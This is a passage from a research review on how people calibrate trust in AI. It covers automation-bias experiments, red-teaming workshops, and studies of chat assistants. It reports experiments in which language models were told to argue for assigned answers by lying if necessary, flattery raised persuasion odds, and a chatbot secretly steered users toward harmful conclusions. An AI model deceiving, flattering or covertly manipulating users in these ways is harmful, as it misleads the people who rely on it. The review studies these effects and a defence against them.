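An earlier experiment found a clearer effect of order, and seeing the system's weaknesses early was partly helpful. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, asked 110 students to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as a limit on how many days a week they could use pineapple. The students had 30 cooking videos and an AI tool that searched them for actions and ingredients. Some students started with rules that the tool handled badly (it was poor at recognising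 pineapple), and others with rules that it handled well.

The students who saw the tool's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules, but they underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. Those who saw its strengths first judged those strengths more accurately but made more mistakes, apparently because they relied on the tool too much.

The two experiments' results may differ because people had different alternatives to trusting the AI. The students in Nourani and colleagues' experiment could watch the videos and check for a pineapple themselves. Participants in the experiment by He and colleagues had only their own opinion of a hotel review, which was on average worse than the AI's. Doubting an AI is more useful to people who have something better to rely on. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer about train times can look at the timetable, but someone who doubts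 its reading of a legal letter may only be able to guess.

A larger and more recent pair of experiments suggests that first impressions matter less than either of these studies implies. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) showed people blurred photographs in which a supposed AI had drawn a box around a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In one experiment, with 359 people, the box was right 60% of the time for everyone, but some people saw most of the errors early and others saw most of them late. When the image was difficult and the AI's box was wrong, participants' final boxes overlapped with the AI's by 19% on average among people who had seen more errors early, and by 24% among the rest. Answers to a questionnaire about trust and accuracy were almost identical in all groups.

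In the other experiment, 354 people did two sessions and believed that the AI had been updated in between. The AI's accuracy in the first session (40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group) made no significant difference to how much people agreed with it in the second. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. If so, people might soon lose any bad impression they got from a workshop, along with anything useful they learned there, because developers release new models so often.

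First impressions may also last longer for experts than for novices. According to *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, an earlier study, *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), found that people who knew the subject trusted a system less after a bad start, while novices adjusted their trust to what they saw later.

### Did people overrate themselves?

He and colleagues also suggest that people relied too little on the AI because they overestimated their own skill. They point to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at something think they are better at it than they are.

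The averages don't support overconfidence as an explanation very well. Participants thought they had got 6.6 of the first ten reviews right and 6.4 of the last ten, after seeing the AI's advice. Their real score over both sets was 6.4 out of ten. They misjudged the AI's score by much more, thinking it had been right 5.8 times out of ten when it had been right eight times. But the least accurate quarter of participants misjudged their own scores more than the others did, by 2.2 reviews on average, so overconfidence may be part of the explanation for them.

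People underestimated the AI this badly before they did any debugging, so neither seeing its failures early nor any other part of the exercise can be the cause. A simpler explanation is that they had no feedback. People who don't know the right answers can judge an AI only by comparing its answers with their own, so whenever they are wrong and the AI is right, they think the AI made the mistake. If this explanation is right, the people who judged reviews least accurately should also have rated the AI lowest. They did so, with the least accurate quarter thinking it had been right 4.7 times out of ten and the most accurate quarter 6.9 times.

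These people were therefore a poor fit for a treatment against overtrust. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer only about a third of the time, even though the AI's was usually better. They needed good evidence of how reliable the AI was, which feedback can supply. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people who learn the correct answer after each question can adjust to a language model's accuracy within a few rounds. The debugging groups in He and colleagues' experiment did get such feedback, but on a misleading set of examples.

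### Failures without a denominator

The AI was wrong on half of the debugging reviews, but on only a fifth of the reviews before and after. An AI that is right 80% of the time would make four or more errors in a random set of eight reviews only about 6% of the time. Anyone who treated the exercise as a fair sample would have concluded that the AI was no better than a coin toss. Participants already thought the AI was right on fewer than six reviews in ten, so the exercise seemed to confirm a mistaken belief.

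People who misjudge the error rate will set β*, the threshold for rejecting an answer, too high or too low. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, β* is 1 for an AI that is right half the time, 4 for this classifier, and about 32 for an assistant that is right 97% of the time. A practice set in which half the answers are wrong would therefore mislead people far more about a good modern assistant than it did about this classifier.

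People do respond to the share of failures they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They could then bid to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it worked. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on simple or complicated diagrams made no significant difference.

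The bids moved in the right direction but not very far. A chance at 50 cents is worth 45 cents if the tool works nine times in ten and 25 cents if it works five times in ten. That is a gap of 20 cents, but the bids differed by only 6. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so those who had seen only one failure may have had good reason to bid less than 45 cents. Still, a practice set with extra failures would probably reduce people's use of a tool more than its reliability warrants.

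It is less clear whether this happened to He and colleagues' participants. In the debugging groups, the average estimate of the AI's score hardly changed, from about 6.0 out of ten to 5.9. Perhaps people realised that the eight reviews weren't typical, or perhaps their estimates were already so low that the exercise could hardly lower them further.

The problem is worse when people attack a model, because they keep going until something breaks. Suppose one assistant gives a wrong answer to one ordinary question in 1,000 and another to one in ten. If a workshop asks everyone to bring back three failures from each, the two collections will look similar, and participants won't be able to tell from them which assistant is safer to use. They would have to count the right answers as well.

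Counting attempts helps, but it doesn't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. At DEF CON, about 15% of the recorded conversations led to an accepted failure, but those participants were trying to make the models fail. Treating their success rate as an ordinary error rate could lead people to overestimate or underestimate a model's reliability. For example, a participant who finds a model very hard to break may conclude that its ordinary answers are nearly always right.

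Working on errors might also make them seem more common, even in a fair sample. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people the output of a supposed face detector. Everybody saw 18 errors in 90 images. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected the errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. Those who made corrections trusted the detector less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved during the session. The researchers later suggested that people remember errors better after spending time on them.

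A follow-up by the same team, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), weakened what would otherwise be direct evidence that hands-on work with failures affects people more than looking at them does. It added new groups to part of the old data, for a total of 107 people. The difference in perceived accuracy was now borderline (p = 0.050) and the difference in trust was not significant, although the abstract still reports that corrections lowered both. People who made corrections were still more inclined to think that the detector had got worse.

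The team ran two new experiments, with 144 and 94 people, in which some participants corrected the list of words that had most influenced a text classifier. Making these corrections had no measurable effect on trust or perceived accuracy. This task is much closer to what He and colleagues' participants did, so better memory for corrected errors probably doesn't explain their results. The team thinks a missed face is plainly a mistake, whereas which words matter most is partly a matter of opinion. A workshop in which a chatbot gets a simple sum wrong might therefore leave a stronger impression than one in which it says something debatable.

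### From a review classifier to a chat assistant

Nobody seems to have repeated He and colleagues' experiment with a conversational assistant. The nearest study with a language model is *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, in which Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) told people where a model tended to fail instead of letting them find out. It bears on the problem of missing denominators, because it includes a way to decide which failures are worth teaching. For any type of question, such as percentages or moral dilemmas, they calculate

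$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{wrong answers of this type}}{\text{all wrong answers}}, \qquad \text{error ratio}=\frac{\text{wrong answers of this type}}{\text{right answers of this type}}$$

A collection of failures can at best show coverage, the share of a model's errors that a type of question accounts for. Whether a warning about that type is useful depends on the error ratio, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, so the right answers must be counted too. Stringham and colleagues looked for types with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning that the model got at least one question in three wrong. On a set of school mathematics problems, they found five such types for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, which together accounted for 38% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, they found one, which accounted for 11%. There may be fewer simple warnings to teach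 people about better models.

They then tested the teaching on 20 people, all doctoral students in language technology or their friends. Participants looked at 20 multiple-choice questions and said whether they would use GPT-3.5 Turbo for each. After learning about the model's strengths and weaknesses, they went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). But the study had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the questions twice.

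The lesson also made people worse at anticipating failures on some topics. On questions about moral scenarios, their success rate dropped from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied warnings that didn't fit. Better predictions also may not lead to better answers, because someone can know that a model is likely to be wrong and still have no better answer of their own. Stringham and colleagues recount that in 2023, Mozannar and colleagues taught people about the same model's weaknesses and found no improvement in the answers people gave with its help.

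The result from He and colleagues may not apply to people who attack chatbots. Their AI gave a one-word verdict, while a chat assistant gives reasons and details that a user can check. Their participants corrected failures that the researchers had chosen, whereas an attacker has to work out how to cause one, which might teach more about how the model behaves. The participants also found the debugging mentally demanding and did it for money, and a game might hold people's attention better.

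The most important difference between this experiment and attacking a chat assistant may be whether the AI's errors follow a pattern. He and colleagues randomly chose whether the AI's advice was right in each debugging task, so its mistakes may have had no pattern for people to learn. If so, the exercise could teach people that the AI was sometimes wrong, but not when to doubt it. People who attack a chat assistant may find errors that follow a pattern, such as miscounting.

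## A spacecraft simulation in which operators met failures during training

Participants in the study by He and colleagues had no reliable way to find out whether a hotel review was fake. Pilots and power plant operators can usually check an automated system's recommendations against their instruments. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied why operators sometimes don't check, and whether they check more after a system has failed during their training.

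These operators don't attack the system, so the experiments aren't evidence about red teaming. But they do measure what people do when a system they have come to depend on is wrong, which is the behaviour that model-breaking workshops are meant to change.

### Missing alarms and wrong advice

Automation bias includes omission errors, in which an operator overlooks a fault because no alarm has sounded, and commission errors, in which an operator follows an automated system's wrong advice. A common cause is complacency, or checking a system less than its reliability warrants.

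People can make both errors with a chat assistant, for example when they ask it to look for problems in a rental contract. If it lists none and they sign without reading the contract, they may make an omission error. If it gets the notice period wrong and they act on that, they make a commission error. Worries about overtrust are mostly about commission errors, and F, the share of wrong answers that people accept, is a commission error rate.

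### A life-support system with an imperfect alarm

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) paid 24 engineering students to run a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within range automatically, but occasionally a valve leaked or a sensor broke. The researchers excluded one student who didn't follow the procedure for finding faults.

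When an automated aid detected a fault, it raised an alarm, displayed a diagnosis and listed the steps for dealing with the problem. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and a graph of the past four minutes. Each reading disappeared after ten seconds, so checking took some effort. As side tasks, the students also had to record a value every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared.

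On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and repair faults without the aid. On the second day, they learned to use it, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. They then practised on ten faults. For half the students, the aid detected all ten, so they knew only from the warning that it could fail. For the other half, it missed two. Students had to record every fault, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done, so nobody could remain unaware of the aid's failures.

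The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled 11 correctly, raised no alarm for the 10th and 13th, and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| | Warning only | Warning and two missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the 10th fault (no alarm) | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the 13th fault (no alarm) | 22.2% | 18.2% |
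| Followed the wrong diagnosis of the 14th fault | about three-quarters | about three-quarters |

Everyone received a warning, so the experiment can't show whether warnings help. But four in five of the students who received only a warning were unprepared for the first fault that came without an alarm.

These percentages come from small numbers of students. The warning-only group should have had 12 students, but its rates correspond to 8 out of 10 for the 10th fault and 2 out of 9 for the 13th. Bahner and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the two missing students had both noticed the 10th fault, the comparison would be 8 out of 12 against 2 out of 11, which would still be fairly unlikely to arise by chance (p is about 0.03 in a one-sided exact test). For the 13th fault, the true rate in the warning-only group could be anywhere between 17% and 42%, depending on what the three missing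 students did.

If the published rates are about right, the warning-only students learned roughly as much from one failure during the test as the others had learned from two in training. The average warning-only student missed 1.02 of the two faults, compared with 0.36 for a student who had met failures in training, and 94% of that gap came from the 10th fault. The training therefore prevented one mistake and gave students little advantage afterwards, though on a real spacecraft one mistake could kill the crew.

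### No protection against a wrong diagnosis

Seventeen of the 23 students followed the wrong diagnosis, and meeting failures in training made no visible difference. By then, all the students had seen the aid miss two faults during the test, and half had also seen it miss two in training. They had learned to watch for faults when no alarm was showing, but not to doubt the aid's diagnoses. On the first nine faults, students opened only about 60% of the readings relevant to checking a diagnosis, and the groups didn't differ in this either.

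With so few people, the experiment could have missed a real benefit. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups extends roughly 35 percentage points in either direction.

More checking seems to have helped. The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But about a fifth of those who followed it (three or four students) had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

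### Training with wrong diagnoses

A companion experiment with the opposite training supports the finding that experience helps only with the kind of failure people have met, which would otherwise rest on only 23 students. In 2006, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper used a similar simulation in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during practice. According to Bahner and colleagues, students who had met wrong diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned about them, but did not check more when no alarm was showing. This last result is less secure because it came from an exploratory analysis, but it is the reverse of the 2008 result.

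A larger experiment confirmed that seeing one wrong diagnosis helps people catch another. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 88 engineering students a more powerful aid, which carried out the repair itself once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. All the students were told that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect. The first diagnosis of the session was wrong for half of them. Everyone then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

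Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed this last diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). This difference of seven people only just reaches significance in an exact test (p is about 0.049). *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes the same 88 students, so it isn't independent support.

The researchers also tracked trust among the students who saw 20 correct diagnoses. An early failure sharply reduced their trust, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the drop. But over the whole two hours, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and there was no sign that this gap was closing. A trust questionnaire given late in that run of correct diagnoses would have missed this lasting difference in checking, because trust had largely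 recovered by then.

This is encouraging for workshops because it means a lesson could survive even after people have started to like the assistant again. But two hours is a short time, and the limits of the lesson seem to last longer. People who train with an aid that misses faults can still be very prone to accept its wrong diagnoses a week later.

One wrong diagnosis helped here, whereas four wrong verdicts on hotel reviews did not help He and colleagues' participants. The most likely reason is that the students in the spacecraft simulation already knew how to tell a wrong diagnosis from a right one, while nobody had comparable skill at recognising fake reviews. In another experiment in the 2012 paper, 14 students worked without any aid, and 13 of them correctly identified a fault that the aid misdiagnosed for everybody else. The students with an aid lacked the habit of using their skill,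 and they could acquire it from a single failure.

Failures were also fairly rare in training. The aid missed two faults in ten in the 2008 experiment, and gave one wrong diagnosis followed by a run of correct ones in the 2012 experiment. So the students had less reason than the people debugging the review classifier to conclude that the aid was no better than chance.

### Looking without seeing

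The same 2012 paper shows that people can check an automated aid's diagnosis and still miss an error. In its first experiment, 42 students each used one of three aids that automated different amounts of the repair. After a long run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 students followed it. The amount of automation made no significant difference.

Eleven of those 18 had opened all the readings they needed. They spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the 11 had looked at the readings without taking them in.

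To test this in the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Of the 11 students who had followed the wrong diagnosis, six hadn't opened everything they needed. The other five had, but four of them couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much lower. The remaining student knew the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and couldn't give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who had caught the error, only four couldn't recall all the readings they had checked.

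Something similar could easily happen with a chat assistant that cites its sources. A user might open a link, see that the page exists and is about the right subject, and accept the answer without noticing that the page contradicts it. Measuring a workshop's effect by counting how many links people open will therefore overestimate how much they check.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on both problems in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They found it in both experts and novices, and in teams as well as individuals. This seems to directly contradict the experiments above, which is strange because Manzey worked on all of them.

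Meeting failures during training made errors less common but didn't eliminate them. Two of the 11 students with failure training still overlooked the 10th fault, and two overlooked the 13th. The experiments are consistent with the review's claim if "prevented" means "eliminated", but they contradict it if the word means "reduced".

The experiments agree that an explicit warning was not enough to prevent errors. Every student received one, yet among those who had never seen the aid fail, the share who made an error at the first failure of the test ranged from a fifth to four-fifths.

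Parasuraman and Manzey's review may also help explain this result. They treat automation bias largely as a problem of attention, with complacency appearing when other tasks compete with monitoring the machine. Someone can know that an aid is fallible and still be busy recording carbon dioxide levels when it fails. Experiencing a failure seems to change where people look, at least for that kind of failure, while a warning doesn't necessarily do so. That would explain why experiencing a failure works better than a warning and why the benefit is so narrow.

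Manzey evidently saw no contradiction. In the 2012 paper, he and his colleagues cite the review to support their suggestion to consider giving operators practical experience of failures during training.

The realistic aim for workshops is to get participants to accept wrong answers less often. Telling them afterwards that they can no longer be fooled would be a mistake.

### The first failure

People tend to do worst the first time an automated system fails after a long run of working properly. This is called the first-failure effect, and the drop from 80% to 22% among the students who received only a warning is a good example.

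The harm from a first failure depends on the type of failure. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), people used a diagnostic aid that worked perfectly for several trials and then, without warning, either disappeared or gave wrong advice. People took longer and became somewhat less accurate when the aid disappeared, but their accuracy fell much further when it gave wrong advice.

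This makes sense, because people whose aid has disappeared know they have to do the work themselves. A chat assistant's fluent wrong answer can likewise do more damage than an outage, which is mostly a nuisance. Wickens and colleagues conclude that an aid should indicate when its confidence is low, which would shift some of the burden from training to design.

The first-failure effect is one of the better arguments for model-breaking workshops. If people are going to handle their first failure badly, they should meet it where nothing is at stake. The obvious reply is that they will soon meet failures in ordinary use, and that the warning-only students seemed to learn just as much from one such failure.

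But a fault in the simulation eventually becomes obvious, because the readings drift far out of range if nobody notices it, and the system stays broken if somebody orders the wrong repair. A wrong answer about a tax rule, however, may never be discovered unless somebody supplies the right one.

Some arithmetic shows how long a user might wait. If an assistant is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent of one another, the number of questions n by which there is an even chance of at least one error satisfies

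$$1-0.97^{n}=0.5, \qquad n=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.97}\approx 23$$

If people recognise only 40% of wrong answers, as in the imaginary workshop, the chance of recognising an error on any one question is 0.03 × 0.4, or 1.2%, and n rises to about 57. In practice, errors cluster by type of task, so someone who asks only easy factual questions could wait much longer to recognise one, while someone who has the assistant count things in photographs would hardly wait. A workshop could make that first recognised error come sooner, if it includes an error of the right kind.

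### From missed alarms to broken rules

Making a model break its rules doesn't show someone that it can get a plain factual question wrong, and these experiments suggest that the difference between the two failures matters. The students in the simulation used one aid on one screen, and within two hours they learned to watch for faults it might miss while still accepting its diagnoses. A jailbreak and a wrong date are arguably less alike than a missed fault and a wrong diagnosis, because a jailbreak happens only when somebody tries to cause it. By analogy, people might leave a workshop convinced that chatbots can't protect secret information, yet still believe their answers about history.

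Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable for operators to judge each function of a system separately, since a faulty alarm is weak evidence about how good the diagnoses are. Likewise, people who jailbreak a model and still trust it on facts may be drawing the conclusion the evidence supports.

The analogy could be wrong, however. Bahner and colleagues point out that their results conflict with an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996), in which distrust did spread from one function of a system to another. A chat assistant also doesn't visibly separate its functions. It reveals secrets, does sums and gives medical advice in the same text box and the same tone, so people may well trust or distrust it as a whole.

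If distrust does spread from a jailbreak, it could become the general distrust of result A, because a jailbreak doesn't show people which factual answers are likely to be wrong. It would be better if suspicion led people to check answers rather than reject them. Checking rarely led the students in the simulation to reject good advice. In the 2012 paper's first experiment, those who had an aid got close to 100% of the diagnoses right as long as the aid was right, even though they checked most of the necessary readings. But they could use the readings to verify a diagnosis in seconds, and users of a chat assistant often have no such quick check.

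Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function that operators will rely on. For an aid that raises alarms and makes diagnoses, this means staging two kinds of failure. A chat assistant has far more functions than any workshop could cover, so organisers would have to choose the kinds of question their participants actually ask, and include ordinary questions that the model gets wrong without provocation. The DEF CON tasks about sums and false facts did this only partly.

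We can't tell from these experiments whether people learn more from causing a failure than from running into one. The operators ran into failures in the middle of their work, when they had other jobs to do and no reason to want the aid to fail. That is much closer to how people use an assistant than an hour of red teaming is. The operators also knew the system well. Before the aid first failed, they had spent at least four hours learning to do its job themselves, whereas contestants at DEF CON had 50 minutes in total.

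## Conversations with an assistant that keeps giving wrong answers

An experimenter told the students in the spacecraft simulation how they were doing, but people who use a chat assistant seldom get such feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn to doubt a bad assistant without it. They had people talk to a language model that was set up to give some wrong answers. People learned to doubt the model only when they saw the correct answers.

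### Four conversations and a test

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The questions are harder than they look. One asks whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. In a trial run, only 19% of people correctly answered that it falls, and the average score over all 30 questions was 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

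Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4.5 or its successor GPT-5. For each question, the researchers gave the model a right or wrong answer and told it to persuade the participant of it, by lying if necessary. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct. The conversations were short, averaging six messages and little more than a minute in the first experiment.

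The first four conversations, called introductory trials, gave the adviser a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time (helpful), half the time (mixed) or never (unhelpful). In the fifth conversation, the final trial, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers measured reliance by how often participants switched. Everyone faced the same kind of disagreement, so differences between the groups should come from the first four conversations.

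Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation (ground-truth feedback). The table shows how often people switched to the adviser's answer in the final trial.

| | People advised | Feedback? | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, conversations | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
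| Experiment 3, conversations | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 4, GPT-5 | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Experiment 4, human advisers | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiments 1 and 2, the final trial used a question the participant felt very unsure about, and the adviser was correct about half the time. In Experiment 3, it used the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the adviser was always wrong and anyone who switched gave up a correct answer. Experiment 3 is also the best test of feedback, because the researchers chose at random who would get it. Of its 420 students, the 217 who aren't in the table saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. Experiment 4 had 386 participants, including those who played the adviser.

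When people in Experiment 3 got feedback, they followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the unhelpful model more often than the helpful one (48% against 38%), but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). In Experiment 2, where people had no firm opinion, about nine in ten switched regardless of the model's record.

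Even after feedback showed that the model had answered all four questions wrong, people in Experiment 1 still followed it 61% of the time, although they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Their uncertainty explains part of this, since the researchers calculated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

People also began with a lot of trust. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 won 83% of the disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any record, compared with 50% for human advisers. A perfect record raised GPT-5's figure only to 90%, which was not a significant increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly lose trust in a model when they see it fail, rather than building trust as it succeeds. This suggests that exposing people to failures could reduce overtrust, as long as they can recognise the failures.

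### Why a convincing error teaches nothing

In the introductory trials, the helpful model agreed with participants on two questions they had confidently got right and disagreed on two they had confidently got wrong. The unhelpful model did the reverse. Either way, participants felt sure of all four answers and saw the model agree with two and disagree with two, so they could recognise the unhelpful model only by the quality of its arguments.

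If the arguments were good enough, participants thought that the model had corrected their mistake. The error then counted in the model's favour.

Something similar applies to anyone who uses an assistant without feedback, because they can judge it only by what they think of its answers. Suppose that people take every answer they accept to be right. As before, H is the share of right answers they accept and F the share of wrong ones. An assistant that is right a share p of the time will then seem to them to have an accuracy of

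$$\text{apparent accuracy} = pH + (1-p)F$$

With the values from before the imaginary workshop (H of 90% and F of 60%), an assistant that is right 97% of the time seems to be right 89% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time seems to be right 84% of the time. The real difference is 17 points, but it appears to be only 5. If people accepted wrong answers as readily as right ones, the apparent difference would disappear, and they could use both assistants for years without finding out which was better.

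Participants did notice some of the errors. When the model disagreed with participants who had no feedback in the introductory trials of Experiment 3, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. In Experiment 2, people without feedback estimated that the unhelpful model had been wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they relied on both equally in the final trial. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

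The experiments may exaggerate how little people learn on their own. The researchers chose questions that mislead people, and 45% of the answers that participants were at least 90% sure of were wrong. In everyday life, people are probably right more often about things they feel sure of, so a very bad assistant would keep contradicting what they know. In older experiments with advice such as guesses at historical dates, people could learn how good an adviser was without feedback. But no popular assistant is wrong every time, and an error rate of three in 100 gives people far fewer errors to notice.

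The models were also instructed to argue for a particular answer. An assistant that makes a mistake without being told to may sound less certain or give a weaker argument, which would make the mistake easier to catch. The participants had no money at stake, so they may not have tried very hard.

### Feedback and over-reliance

Feedback taught people how much to trust the model in general, but it also seems to have made them over-rely on a reliable model when it was wrong. In Experiment 3, 67% of the people who had seen the helpful model get everything right let it talk them out of a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had talked to the same model without feedback. The researchers didn't test this comparison separately, but with roughly 50 people in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

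It was reasonable for these people to defer somewhat to an adviser that had just been right four times out of four. But today's best assistants are more like the helpful model than the unhelpful one, at least on simple questions. An assistant that is right 97% of the time will get four questions in a row right 89% of the time.

In Experiment 4, GPT-5 was right in about half of the final trials, so the results show how well people told its right answers from its wrong ones. People switched to its answer 78% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. Their sensitivity to the difference (d′) was 0.44, about as poor as in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined. But people in those datasets were too reluctant to accept advice, while people in Experiment 4 were very willing to (response bias c = −0.55).

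The comparison is rough, because the people and questions differed and GPT-5 was trying to persuade. Still, it suggests that overtrust may be a bigger problem with chat assistants than with the systems in the older datasets. If so, there would be overtrust for a workshop to try to reduce.

Prior knowledge helped people judge the model's arguments only if they were confident in that knowledge. Jones and colleagues pooled the trials in which the model's record couldn't have affected the comparison. Among people who started out 90% confident in their own answer, the model was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with about 1 point among people who started out 50% confident. People often ask an assistant about things they aren't sure of, which is when they are least able to catch its mistakes.

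### Flattery and careful thinking

The researchers also used a language model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. Flattery was the only tactic that predicted successful persuasion in all of their analyses. After they allowed for the other tactics, the odds of persuasion were 1.8 times as high in conversations with flattery. When the flattery came in the model's first message, the odds were 2.5 times as high.

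This doesn't prove that flattery works. The researchers didn't control when the model flattered people, so it may have complimented those who were already starting to agree with it. Flattery isn't necessary for persuasion, since GPT-5 was very persuasive but flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. Learning to recognise flattery would therefore probably give people only limited protection.

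People who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were somewhat harder to persuade. The model's success rate was about 4 percentage points lower among people who scored one standard deviation higher on this trait. Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability showed no protective effect, although people who said they knew more did get more questions right on their own.

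Arguing with the model wasn't a reliable test of its answers. Across the four experiments, the language models gave in during 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a wrong answer, mostly when the participant had started out disagreeing with them. All of these cases involved GPT-4.5, while GPT-5 never gave in across 702 conversations. Both had instructions not to change their answer, so an ordinary assistant might back down more easily. Even so, an assistant's refusal to back down is weak evidence that it is right.

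### Fifteen skin lesions without a diagnosis

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) also withheld the correct answers from participants. They showed 418 British adults images of 15 skin lesions with an AI's predictions. Each image came with a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was.

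Before the task, the researchers gave five groups different introductions. The first group saw no example predictions, the second saw high-confidence predictions, the third saw low-confidence ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction even though the lesion was the same.

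This fifth group knew the most about the AI's limits, but its trust ratings averaged 73 out of 100, compared with 67 for the group that saw no examples. It also thought the AI was more accurate. Perhaps the developers' openness about the AI's flaws reassured people. The other introductions made little difference to trust.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with 15 cases didn't improve calibration, the match between people's trust and the AI's accuracy. Their evidence is indirect. Their statistical models didn't give reliable estimates of how the gap between trust and accuracy changed from case to case, so they report only that average trust changed little. That could happen if nobody learned anything, or if people came to trust the right predictions more and the wrong ones less.

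They also argue that the cases people saw mattered far more than the introduction. The set of cases, one of five, explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and accuracy, while the introduction explained only about 3% more. However, the AI was right more often in some sets than in others, so the gap would have varied from set to set even if everyone had rated every prediction at 70. In the trust ratings themselves, the set explained about 6% of the variation and the introduction another 5%, so the two mattered about equally.

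The participants never had to accept or reject a prediction, so the experiment didn't measure reliance directly. But its results fit those from the conversations, where repeated use without feedback didn't change how much people relied on the model.

### Revealing manipulation as it happens

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested DISARM, a display that labels a chatbot's manipulative messages during the conversation. They had 488 people in the United States ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they had chosen, such as how far to trust companies with their data. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful conclusion. For 238 of the participants, the display appeared after the chatbot's third reply, and they could click on a message to see the manipulative wording, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim behind it. The others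 talked to the same chatbot without the display.

Without the display, people's agreement with the statement that the chatbot was promoting rose by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale; the display reduced that rise by 78%, to 3.3 points.

The display also lowered people's opinion of that particular chatbot. On seven-point scales, people with the display rated the chatbot 2.8 for being ethical, compared with 4.6 among people without it, and 3.5 for having good intentions, compared with 5.0. Their intention to act on its advice fell less, from 4.2 to 3.2. That effect was 0.52 standard deviations, compared with about 0.85 for the ratings of ethics and intentions.

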